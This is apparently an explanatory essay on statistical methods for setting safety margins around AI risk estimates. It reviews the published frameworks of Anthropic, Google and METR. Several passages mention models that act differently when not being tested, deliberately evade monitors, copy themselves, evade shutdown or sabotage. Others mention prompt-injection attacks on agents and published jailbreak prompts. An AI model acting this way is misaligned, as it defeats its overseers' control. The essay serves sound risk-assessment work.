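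On one problem, with a majority vote of 16 attempts, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. All three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or a failure rate of 0.001%, and the lowest of these rates is 25 times that. For models with no failures in a million tests of a problem, the upper end of the 99% interval was 0.00053%, which meets the standard.

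These rates apply to majority votes on evenly mixed versions of one problem. A product that answers once will fail more often if voting removes random mistakes. The failure rate will also be higher if 2/7 is more common in real use than in the test. Estimating the failure rate in real use requires a realistic figure for how often each input occurs, which is much harder to obtain for open-ended conversation than for a problem with a few blanks to fill in.

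### Estimating risk from a network's internals

All these methods observe a model's behaviour, so they can miss a failure that occurs only when the model has strong evidence that it isn't being tested. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one.

The approach starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, an approximate distribution of the network's internal activity. The last layer belongs to a detector that labels actions as catastrophic or not, and the estimated risk is the probability that it assigns to "catastrophic". For example, if a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. This multiplication assumes the features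 are independent. If one cause activates all 20, the true figure could be as high as 1%, so a useful method must find such causes.

The center admitted in that proposal that it did not know how to build the detector and that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling. *Competing with sampling* describes the center's shift in 2025 towards the more specific goal of beating random sampling at predicting a network's outputs. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this work, that if one can estimate something by random sampling, one can estimate it at least as well by analysing the network's structure.

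*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved this goal for simple networks with random weights. The method tracks the mean and variance of each layer's activity, along with higher-order measures of how that activity departs from a normal distribution. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. With the same computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695.

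The result does not yet apply to trained networks, where the method may ignore the departures that matter. Even on random networks, the most detailed version did worse than sampling when the team went from four hidden layers to eight without widening them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the center's summary, describes trained networks as essential for practical use and likely to be much harder.

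The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. In *returning to arc*, its new executive director estimates about a 10% chance that the center will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach won't work, the director sees a significant chance that the center will find out within 6 to 12 months. A developer setting a margin now cannot use this method.

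### From an estimate to a margin

A developer can set a failure margin by taking the upper bound of its estimated failure rate and adding an allowance for each error the bound does not cover. For example, the estimate might be 2 failures per million queries, with a 95% upper bound of 4 and a limit of 20.

The next source of error is misgrading by the AI judge that usually decides which responses are harmful. When failures are very rare, most of the responses it flags can be false alarms. If one response in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then about 99% of the flagged responses are harmless. False alarms overstate the risk, and people can remove them by reading the flagged responses. Missed failures are more dangerous. To estimate how many the judge misses, people can grade responses from an altered model like the one Angell and colleagues used,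 which produces plenty of harmful responses, and compare their grades with the judge's. If this shows that the judge may miss up to a third of failures, the bound rises from 4 to 6 per million.

The developer must also allow for changes in how people use the system. Suppose half the failures come from a topic that makes up 1% of queries, and the developer thinks the topic's share of queries could triple. Failures on this topic would rise from 3 to 9 per million, while other failures would stay at about 3.

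| After allowing for | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the estimate itself) | 2 |
| Sampling error | 4 |
| Failures the judge misses | 6 |
| Growth in the riskiest topic | 12 |

The system is still within its limit of 20, and the margin so far is a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings. The allowances for sampling and misgrading should each hold 97.5% of the time so that, by the union bound, both hold together at least 95% of the time.

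The developer should be most suspicious of the first bound. With importance sampling, the developer should repeat the estimate with a differently altered model and use the higher result, although both estimates could miss the same type of failure. The zero-failure bound from plain sampling is much looser but does not depend on the altered model. For an extreme-value forecast without an interval, the developer can repeatedly use a smaller part of its test data to forecast a larger part, then apply a factor large enough to cover 95% of the forecast errors.

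Deliberate attacks do not fit into this calculation and, like the broken safeguard, need their own scenario. Suppose someone publishes a prompt that defeats the safeguards half the time. If 16 queries per million, or one in 62,500, contain that prompt, they will use up the remaining allowance of 8 failures per million. The developer cannot estimate from ordinary queries how soon that will happen, so it should work out in advance how quickly it could detect and block such a prompt.

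## Setting a margin when the error distribution is unknown

A developer with thousands of test runs can estimate the tail of the error distribution from the most extreme results. Nobody has thousands of past growth forecasts or elicitation gaps, so the shape of those errors is unknown and will probably remain so. The methods below, listed roughly in order of how much they assume, can still produce a margin. Those that assume little need either a very large margin or more data than most developers have.

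### Cantelli's inequality

Cantelli's inequality needs only a mean and a finite variance. Whatever the distribution, the chance of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most

1 / (1 + k²)

To prove the formula, let d be the deviation from the mean and u any positive number. If d is at least kσ, then (d + u)² is at least (kσ + u)². The average of (d + u)² is σ² + u², because d averages zero. The probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level, so the probability that d is at least kσ is at most (σ² + u²) / (kσ + u)². This bound is smallest when u = σ/k, which gives the formula.

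Setting the bound equal to the acceptable exceedance probability ε gives the coverage factor:

k = √(1/ε − 1)

The table applies it to the running example, with its bias of 1.5 doublings, pooled standard deviation of 1.118 and 32-hour threshold.

| Target | Coverage factor | Margin in doublings | As a factor | Highest acceptable measurement | Margin if the distribution has a single peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
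| 95% | 4.36 | 6.37 | 83 | 23 minutes | 4.64 |
| 99% | 9.95 | 12.6 | 6,300 | 18 seconds | 8.87 |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | 36.8 | 120 billion | 1 microsecond | 25.0 |

A developer could live with the 95% margin for a weak model. No useful system would pass at 99.9%.

The margins are so large because the inequality must hold even for distributions with only two values, a common small error and a rare large one. For example, the safeguard with a 10% chance of failing had a bias of 0.4 doublings and a standard deviation of 1.2. Cantelli's factor for a 90% target is 3, which gives a margin of 0.4 + 3 × 1.2 = 4 doublings. That is exactly the loss when the safeguard breaks, so no smaller factor would be safe for every distribution.

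The last column uses the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which also assumes that the distribution of the total error has a single peak. For ε ≤ 1/6, its coverage factor is √(4/(9ε) − 1). Assuming a single peak reduces the 95% margin by 1.7 doublings, but the assumption can fail if a safeguard either holds or breaks, since this can produce two peaks.

Both inequalities require the true standard deviation, but the developer has only an estimate. If the standard deviation of the elicitation gap is 1.6 doublings instead of 0.8, Cantelli's 95% margin is 9.26 doublings. If the original figures are right but the errors may be correlated in some unknown way, the pooled standard deviation could be as high as 1.9, which raises the margin to 9.78 doublings, a factor of about 880. If the variance is infinite, Cantelli's inequality gives no margin.

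### The worst of 59 runs

Nuclear engineers use a method, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, that doesn't need a variance. They run a computer model of an accident many times, each time with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, and record a result such as the peak temperature of the fuel. They take the highest result as their upper limit.

The highest of N independent results lies below a given quantile only if all N do. If γ is the share of cases below that quantile, the chance that the highest result is above it is

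confidence = 1 − γ^N

For γ = 0.95, 59 runs give just over 95% confidence. Covering 99% of cases with the same confidence takes 299 runs, and covering 99.9% takes 2,995. The same calculation gives the upper bound on a failure rate after a test with no failures, but here it uses the size of each result instead of a pass or fail.

A limit set at the highest value in a sample depends heavily on luck. In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Pál and Makai (2002) drew 1,000 samples of 58 values from a skewed distribution with a known 95% quantile of 27.7. The highest value was above 27.7 in 949 samples, as the formula predicts, but it ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. An unlucky sample could lead an engineer to reject a safe design or to accept a limit that is too low without any sign of a problem. Using the second-highest value makes the limit vary less, but 95/95 coverage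 then requires 93 runs.

Pál and Makai also warn against testing related outputs one at a time. If temperature and pressure each stay within their limits in 95% of cases, both may do so in only 90%.

A developer of an AI agent that handles money could run it on 59 randomly chosen tasks in a simulation and record the loss on each. A margin equal to the largest loss would cover 95% of such tasks with 95% confidence. But the losses on the other 5% could be any size, and an agent that does thousands of tasks a day will encounter one of those tasks within minutes.

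The method is much harder to apply to the total error of an assessment. Fifty-nine runs of one model with the same prompts and tools share one elicitation error, so they count as a single observation of it. A developer would need 59 earlier systems whose true ability or risk it later learned. The developer in the opening example had ten. The largest of their errors, 0.16, covers 90% of cases with only 65% confidence, and 95% of cases with 40% confidence.

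If the errors in the running example were in fact normal, a margin set at the largest of 59 past errors would average about 4.1 doublings, moderately more than the 3.34 from the normal method.

### Margins from past total errors

Conformal methods also use past total errors, but they need fewer of them because they make a weaker promise. The developer sorts n past errors from smallest to largest and takes as its margin the one in position

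(n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

The probability that the next error exceeds the margin is then at most ε. The developer doesn't have to split the error into sources, estimate correlations or subtract a bias, because each past error already includes all of these.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past errors and the next one is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 errors, so its chance of being the largest is 1/(n + 1). With ten past errors and a 90% target, the position is 9.9, rounded up to 10. The developer in the opening example would therefore need a margin of 0.16, because its rough figure of 0.08 is guaranteed to hold only 9 times in 11. With a limit of 0.25, the system would need an estimate of 0.09 or lower.

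A 95% target needs at least 19 past errors, a 99% target needs 99, and a 99.9% target needs 999. The conformal method needs only 19 errors for a 95% target, while Wilks's method needs 59, because the conformal 95% is an average over all the records the developer might have had. The largest of 19 errors has only a 62% chance of covering at least 95% of future cases. If the errors in the running example were normal, the largest of 19 would average about 3.6 doublings.

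Errors in assessing AI systems are probably not exchangeable. METR's error bars widened as models became too capable for its tasks, and its growth forecasts were too low twice in a row, so the next error may well be larger than most past ones. A partial remedy is to divide each past error by the standard deviation the developer estimated at the time, rank these ratios, and multiply the ratio at the chosen rank by the current estimate of the standard deviation. Only the ratios then have to be exchangeable. This corrects only for growth in errors that the developer foresaw.

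Exchangeability is easier to defend for a system's individual outputs, which are plentiful. Researchers have applied conformal risk control to them, a method that, as *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) explains, extends conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to any loss with a known maximum. The developer has a filter with an adjustable threshold and n labelled examples. It picks the loosest threshold for which

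(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the maximum loss and α is the limit on the expected loss. With 999 examples, a loss of 1 for each failure and a limit of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine failures. The added B is the safety margin. It allows for the next output being as bad as possible.

A system can meet a limit on its average failure rate and still fail in the cases that matter most. Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands with separate fields for details such as an email's recipient and text. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fields name the recipient of a payment and an attacker controls all 10. If every other field is correct, the failure rate is 1%, so the system meets a 1% limit. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, therefore give each type of field its own threshold and risk limit. They tested this with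 six language models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two sets of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. Of the methods they compared, theirs stayed within the separate limits most consistently, including against attacks that adapted to the defence. The formal guarantee still requires exchangeable data or a fresh calibration.

A deployed model may also keep learning. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) notes that methods calibrated once need exchangeability, while those that adjust during use typically control only the long-run average. A system could meet a yearly average and still be far over its limit for a week. The paper proposes a rule that bounds the risk of released outputs at every point in time, but the bound exceeds the target by an amount that shrinks only as more outputs are released.

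Conformal margins also can't simply be added, because the sum of two 95% margins for separate errors is not a 95% margin for the total error (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*). A developer with a separate record for each error can use the union bound to divide among the errors the acceptable probability of exceeding the margin, but the total margin can then be much larger than necessary. For ten equal, independent normal errors and a 99.9% target, it is 3.8 times as large as the margin calculated from their combined distribution. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses a similar problem in systems that pass a query from one model to another, where checks on the separate stages do not automatically control the risk of the whole system.

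### Gaussian overbounding

Satellite navigation for aircraft needs bounds on individual errors that can be combined into a bound on the total position error. The individual errors come from satellite clocks, the atmosphere and reflected signals, and their distributions are often lopsided or heavy-tailed. Engineers replace each distribution with a normal distribution wide enough to give large errors at least as much probability, then combine the standard deviations of these normal distributions by root-sum-of-squares.

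For an error centred on zero, the replacement has to satisfy

P(error > x) ≤ 1 − Φ(x/σ)

for every positive x, with the mirror image for negative x. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value is below z. The engineer looks for the smallest σ that works. If the real errors are independent, symmetric and single-peaked, the pooled normal distribution is also at least as pessimistic as the real total.

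In the running example, suppose the elicitation error has the heavy-tailed t-shape used earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. It exceeds 4.72 doublings one time in 1,000, so a normal distribution must have a standard deviation of 4.72 / 3.09, or 1.53, to match it there. Pooling 1.53 with 0.5 and 0.6 gives 1.72, and the 99.9% margin is 6.80 doublings. This overbound is a third of a doubling larger than the exact margin of 6.48, which can be calculated only if the distribution is known perfectly. The ordinary normal method gave 4.95.

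No normal distribution can bound an entire power-law tail. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers working on global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) therefore require the bound to hold only up to a chosen quantile beyond their target. The choice of quantile greatly affects the margin. If the developer extends the bound on the elicitation error from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the bound's standard deviation rises to 2.76 and the 99.9% margin rises to 10.4 doublings.

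Engineers can relax the other conditions if they accept a larger margin. Paired overbounding uses two normal distributions, one shifted to each side, and requires only that the errors be independent, but the shifts add up like biases. Maliet and colleagues instead keep a single normal distribution and multiply the final allowance by a factor from a table. At three standard deviations, the factor is 1.19 for five errors and 2.57 for 100. In the running example, a factor of 1.19 would raise the margin from 6.80 to about 7.8 doublings, and the errors would no longer have to be symmetric or single-peaked.

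A normal distribution wide enough to fit the tail overstates ordinary errors. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a Cauchy distribution for the middle, where its sharp peak fits better, and a normal one for the tails. Compared with older methods, this cut the average bound on vertical position error by 15% for symmetric errors and by 21% to 47% for asymmetric ones. Liu and colleagues train a neural network to choose the bound from current conditions, such as a satellite's height above the horizon. Their bounds were also tighter, but training enforces them only at a finite set of quantiles.

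The independence condition is the weakest point. According to Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?*, independence is "virtually never true" for satellite errors, since the same atmosphere and the same nearby buildings affect several signals at once. The article also notes that engineers have to assume the shape of the tail beyond their data. AI developers have both problems and much less data than Liu and colleagues, who had more than 3 million measurements of ionospheric error alone. An AI developer might have enough data to overbound the mistakes of an AI judge, but not the errors in its own growth forecasts.

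#### Landing by camera

Researchers are now adapting the aviation approach to machine learning. In work by Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, a neural network finds the corners of a runway in a camera image, and a second program calculates the aircraft's position from them. The protection level is an upper bound on the error in that position:

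protection level = worst undetected fault + k × σ

The first term covers faults, such as mistaking another edge for the end of the runway. A consistency check compares the corners with each other, and the method calculates the largest error a fault could cause while still having a high enough chance of passing the check. The second term covers ordinary noise, which the method assumes is normally distributed.

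If the protection level exceeds the largest safe error, the system is marked unavailable and the crew relies on other instruments. With only four corners as reference points, that would happen often. In simulations, the protection level for distance along the runway was more than 700 m when the aircraft was 2 km away. At 1 km, using 20 reference points instead of four cut it from over 400 m to about 32 m, because extra points make faults easier to detect.

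Bruvik and colleagues assumed that the network misplaces each point once in 10,000 images, independently of the other points. They had no data on the actual rate and had not yet tested the bounds on real runway images. In an earlier paper on such a system, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), the consistency check caught a runway end that the network had misplaced by 184 m. That check, too, is based on the assumption that ordinary errors follow the normal distributions the network predicts.

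### Simulation and borrowed distributions

A developer willing to assume a full distribution for each error can simulate the total by drawing one value for each error, adding them, and repeating this many times. The 95% margin is the value that 95% of the totals fall below. The method can handle broken safeguards, lopsided errors and sums of products, which a single pooled standard deviation describes poorly. Computing time is rarely a problem. In 100,000 draws, about 100 totals exceed a 99.9% margin, which is enough to estimate the exceedance probability to within about 10%.

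More simulation draws do not correct a wrong assumption, and it is easy to make one about how errors depend on each other. Simulations often model this dependence with a copula, a formula for how the ranks of several errors go together, whatever the distribution of each. The choice of copula can matter a lot for extreme errors. If two errors have a correlation setting of 0.5 and one is in its worst 0.1%, the other is too about 5% of the time under a copula based on the normal distribution, but roughly 30% of the time under a copula based on a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Ten past errors are too few to show which copula is right.

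Where there is no loss data for AI, Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process that has a record. To model a warehouse robot run by AI, for example, an analyst could start from the picking times of conventional robots and add a small chance p of a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution:

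P(loss > x) = (1 − p) × P(borrowed loss > x) + p × P(extreme loss > x)

The analyst can choose p by judgement and update it as incidents accumulate, or start with the old distribution unchanged and refit it to data from the AI system.

Perrier illustrates this with an invented delivery company that can use AI for forecasting, picking and delivery. Two kinds of simulation gave these results:

| | No AI | AI for picking only | AI for all three |
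|---|---|---|---|
| Copula model: 95% quantile of the total | 42.8 | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Copula model: average of the worst 5% | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| Markov model: 95% quantile of the total | 91.4 | 127.6 | 166.6 |
| Markov model: average of the worst 5% | 129.8 | 165.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula model, full automation with AI makes the 95% margin smaller but the worst cases worse, so a company that looked only at the margin would miss the danger. Full automation also makes the worst cases worse in the Markov model, where each stage moves between working and failed states, but there it requires a larger 95% margin.

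The numbers are hypothetical, and some are odd. The copula model's total adds a forecasting error in percent to two lengths of time. Its "extreme" forecasting errors average 3.7, while ordinary ones have a standard deviation of 10, so the errors meant to represent rare forecasting disasters are on average smaller than ordinary ones.

Borrowing data from another field is justified to the extent that the same mechanism produces the losses in both. Records of outages caused by faulty software updates are a reasonable guide to a bad update to an AI system, because in both cases one change reaches every user at once, but they are a poor guide to a model that deliberately evades its monitors. The developer should also check that the two fields are similar in scale and in how quickly people notice and stop a failure.

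Early data will test the borrowed distribution mostly on small losses, but the margin depends on p, the probability of an extreme loss. If p is 2% and ordinary losses stay small, the 99% margin is the median of the extreme losses. If p is 0.5%, the 99% margin hardly reflects extreme losses. A developer who borrows a distribution should therefore report the margin for several values of p.

### Limiting what can be lost

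Sometimes every defensible margin is too large to allow deployment. The developer can then reduce the harm an error could do, so the estimate matters less.

A staged release limits how many failures can occur before anyone notices. After n queries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system failing at that rate would fail about 3f times in a next stage with f times as many queries, which is about 30 failures if the stage is ten times larger and 6 if it is twice as large. Smaller steps reduce the possible loss but take longer, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes 6 tenfold steps or about 20 doublings. This works only if failures become visible before the next stage begins and new users behave like earlier ones.

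Caps make the worst case finite and, when the tail is very heavy, greatly reduce the average loss. They also make it possible to use Cantelli's inequality, which requires a finite variance, and conformal risk control, which requires a maximum loss. For an agent that makes payments, the cap should apply to all its copies combined, since a cap of $1,000 per copy still allows a loss of $10 million if one fault affects 10,000 copies. Software outside the model should enforce the cap so that the model cannot change or bypass it.

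Reversible actions give people time to correct mistakes. An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the next day. If reviewers stop 90% of harmful actions before they become final, harm falls by a factor of ten. That is 3.3 doublings, about as much as the 95% margin in the running example. But the 90% is another estimate, and it holds only while the reviewers can keep up.

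The system can also decline some of its work, as the landing system does when its protection level is too high. *Taming Variability* (2025) describes a gate for language models that releases an output, withholds it, tries again or passes it to a person, with a threshold set by conformal risk control. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of inputs that such a system must decline:

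(μ − α) / (M − α)

Here μ is the average loss without the gate, α is the limit and M is the largest possible loss. A model that fails 5% of the time must decline at least 4% of inputs to get its failure rate on the rest down to 1%. A real gate has to decline more than that because it won't pick out failures perfectly.

These measures do much less for a capability margin. If a model can help someone build a weapon, one user and a few conversations may be enough, and nobody can take back the instructions. A developer also cannot cap or recall a model once it has published the weights. Before release, the developer can instead decide to restrict access to vetted users or approve the model for a shorter period. If neither brings the risk within the limit, it should not release the model.

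### Which method fits which data

| What the developer has | Method | What it costs | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mean and standard deviation for each error, and nothing on their shape | Cantelli's inequality | 6.37 doublings at 95% in the running example, and impractical at 99.9% | The standard deviations may be guesses |
| At least 19 past total errors from comparable systems | Conformal margin | About 3.6 doublings at 95% if the errors are normal | The next system may differ from earlier ones |
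| At least 59 independent results | Wilks limit | About 4.1 doublings at 95% if the errors are normal; 2,995 results for 99.9% | Runs that share a test setup share its error |
| Thousands of measurements of each error | Gaussian overbounding | 6.80 doublings at 99.9% with one heavy-tailed error | The errors must be independent |
| Thousands of test queries with a failure probability for each | Extreme-value forecast | Many samples per query | Real queries may differ from the test |
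| Loss data only from a similar field | Simulation with a lookalike distribution | Results for several tails and kinds of dependence | The analyst chooses the tail |
| No usable data, or a margin too large to afford | Staged release, caps, reversible actions | Slower or narrower use | Some harms need only one failure |

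## Judging a margin that has been set

A reviewer should be able to recalculate a margin from the developer's records. To do this, the reviewer needs answers to six questions. The table lists the answers for the running example with a 95% target.

| Question | Answer for the running example |
|---|---|
| Which errors does the margin cover? | Measurement, growth after the test and the elicitation gap |
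| What are the bias and standard deviation of each, and where do they come from? | Measurement: 0 and 0.5 doublings, from METR's error bars. Growth: 1.0 and 0.6, from METR's trend and one missed forecast. Elicitation: 0.5 and 0.8, mostly judgement |
| How did the developer combine them? | It added the biases and pooled the standard deviations by root-sum-of-squares |
| What did it assume about dependence and tails? | No correlation, and a normal total |
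| How likely is the true value to be over the limit anyway? | 5%, or 12% if every correlation is 0.5 |
| What would make the developer revise the margin? | The end of the 4.3-month approval, a new tool, or growth above a stated amount |

Leaving out an error source makes a margin smaller, so a margin built from an incomplete list can look more precise than it is. Without the elicitation gap, the margin in the running example would be 2.28 doublings instead of 3.34, and the chance of crossing the threshold would be 24% instead of 5%. A reviewer can use the EU Code's three kinds of uncertainty as a checklist and ask which figures in the calculation cover each one.

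A trigger for revision needs a number too. A trigger such as "if progress is faster than expected" lets the developer decide when that has happened. In the running example, the developer could promise to reassess if time horizons rise by more than 1.6 doublings (the growth bias plus one standard deviation) during the approval.

### Buffers that companies have published

In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a sixfold buffer between the point where its tests for dangerous abilities trigger and the level of real concern. It measured this buffer in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. The company promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

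The buffer is 2.6 doublings of effective compute, and tests are 2 doublings apart. A model that falls just short of the trigger in one test could be 2 doublings further on by the next. That leaves 0.6 doublings, a factor of 1.5, for every other error. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than 2.3 doublings of training compute, so a single technique that the testers missed could have been worth several times the remaining 0.6.

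Anthropic had separately covered part of this error by defining the dangerous level to include whatever a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost, using the best techniques the company knew. The remaining 0.6 doublings therefore had to cover mainly techniques nobody had invented yet and mistakes in the tests themselves. The company attached no probability to the sixfold figure, so a reviewer cannot tell how often it was supposed to be enough.

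The policy was clearer about what would happen when a test triggered. If the next level of security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If a model already in use proved more capable than the tests had found, the company would stop offering it to new customers while checking for serious risks.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets no numerical buffer. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that readers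 need to judge the risk. The trust that helps govern the company can also request a review.

One current threshold, Anthropic's for automated research, does allow for growth. It counts as reached if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation is a plausible cause. Acting on an expectation gives earlier warning, but how much earlier depends on a forecast with no stated error.

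Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. The distance between an alert threshold and the critical level therefore has to cover growth in capability between assessments. Google calls this distance a "safety buffer" but does not give its size. It may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is inadequate, but it does not specify that rate.

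When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the company may change the alert threshold. The change could be a sensible correction to a test that triggers too early, or repeated changes could gradually use up the buffer. To tell which, a reviewer needs a record of every change, the evidence for it and the remaining distance to the critical level.

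Google also gives a reason to expect a small elicitation gap in automating AI research. It does not think other groups will put much more effort into this than it does, so its own experience is a good guide to what its models can do there. In other fields, it accepts that outsiders may try much harder than its testers and that its tests must be conservative.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, based mainly on the EU Code. It repeats the Code's three kinds of uncertainty but gives no formula for combining them. However, a reviewer can directly use the forecast it calls for, which gives 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for when the developer will exceed its current risk tier. If the 10th percentile is five months away, then by the developer's own forecast there is a 10% chance that it will exceed the tier before a five-month approval covering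 its new models ends.

### Auditing a "reasonable margin"

METR itself made a claim of this kind in August 2025, in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. It considered whether GPT-5 could dramatically speed up AI research, copy itself and evade shutdown, or sabotage its developer's work. It concluded that the model fell short of the abilities these threats require "by a reasonable margin".

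METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes. It suggested raising the level of concern once a model's horizon passed 40 hours, which is 4.1 doublings above the estimate. The upper half of the interval gives a standard deviation of 0.49 doublings, almost exactly the figure in the running example.

If the example's figures for growth and elicitation also apply and the errors are independent, there is about a 1% chance that the true horizon passes 40 hours within 4.3 months. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 5%. So the margin was reasonable for a 95% target but too small for 99.9%, which would require a margin of 4.95 doublings even with independent errors.

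Later evidence supports the measurement. When METR moved GPT-5 to its larger set of tasks, the estimate rose by 0.6 doublings, which is a little more than one standard deviation and still leaves 3.5 doublings.

The choice of limit matters more. METR's sample framework sets a risk tier for AI research at projects that take experts eight hours, also with 50% reliability. GPT-5 was only 1.8 doublings below that tier, and the same calculation gives a 39% chance of crossing it. The two limits have different purposes, since the eight-hour tier calls for stronger safeguards. The sample framework also does not necessarily reflect METR's view of an ideal one. But a reviewer who checks the errors without checking where the limit came from could approve a margin that protects against the wrong thing.

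METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI about how the company had trained the model. If those assurances were wrong, a margin measured in doublings of time horizon would not help.

### What outside assessors found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

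Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. None expressed it as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not state the highest probability of such harm it would accept. Without an acceptable probability, a developer has no basis for choosing a coverage factor. No company had a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

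These scores are based on companies' written commitments, regardless of their quality. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch anything, or badly because it hasn't published its careful practices. The scores also predate the current Anthropic and Google policies. Still, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new science.

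In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

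If the risk is low because capability is limited, the margin will be used up as capability grows, and the conclusion will no longer hold. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider working from the public report would have made the allowance for safeguard failure too small.

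### Judgement or formulas

Anthropic explained in the policy's change log why it dropped the sixfold buffer. It had found that new research could make specific methods obsolete, and that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or trigger far below the level of concern. The science of evaluations was also too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be, though Anthropic still regarded this as a goal. Nobody knew, for example, how much more dangerous six times the effective compute would make a model.

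Stelling and colleagues reply that a company with no stated tolerance still has an implicit one in the safeguards it accepts, which outsiders can't easily examine. Stating a limit also lets outsiders see when the company later weakens it. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Because the draft was public, outsiders could see that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds in cyber tests.

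Anthropic acknowledges that its flexible approach creates a difficulty, because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Outside audits can hold a company to account even when its public commitments are loose, as Stelling and colleagues accept, but an auditor with no number to check can only give a second opinion.

On balance, the developers' argument is a better case for setting a provisional number than for setting none. If an error is poorly known, the developer can give it a larger standard deviation and revise the figure later, provided it keeps the old one on record. The developer must still choose the figures by judgement, but a reviewer can dispute each one separately.

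### Two proposals for numerical limits

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for all companies and treats uncertainty differently for each of three risks.

For cyberattacks, the lowest threshold uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model crosses it if, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. Anterola and colleagues chose the lower end so that the decision would not depend on a single noisy result. But with the exact interval they use, one successful run puts the lower end above zero, so a model crosses the threshold if it completes the attack even once. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs, Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none of 10.

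This rule can miss a capability that the model has. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and ten failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of runs in advance so that a developer can't choose a small number after seeing the results. The fixed token budget is a second weakness, because success rates rise as models use more tokens and show no sign of levelling off.

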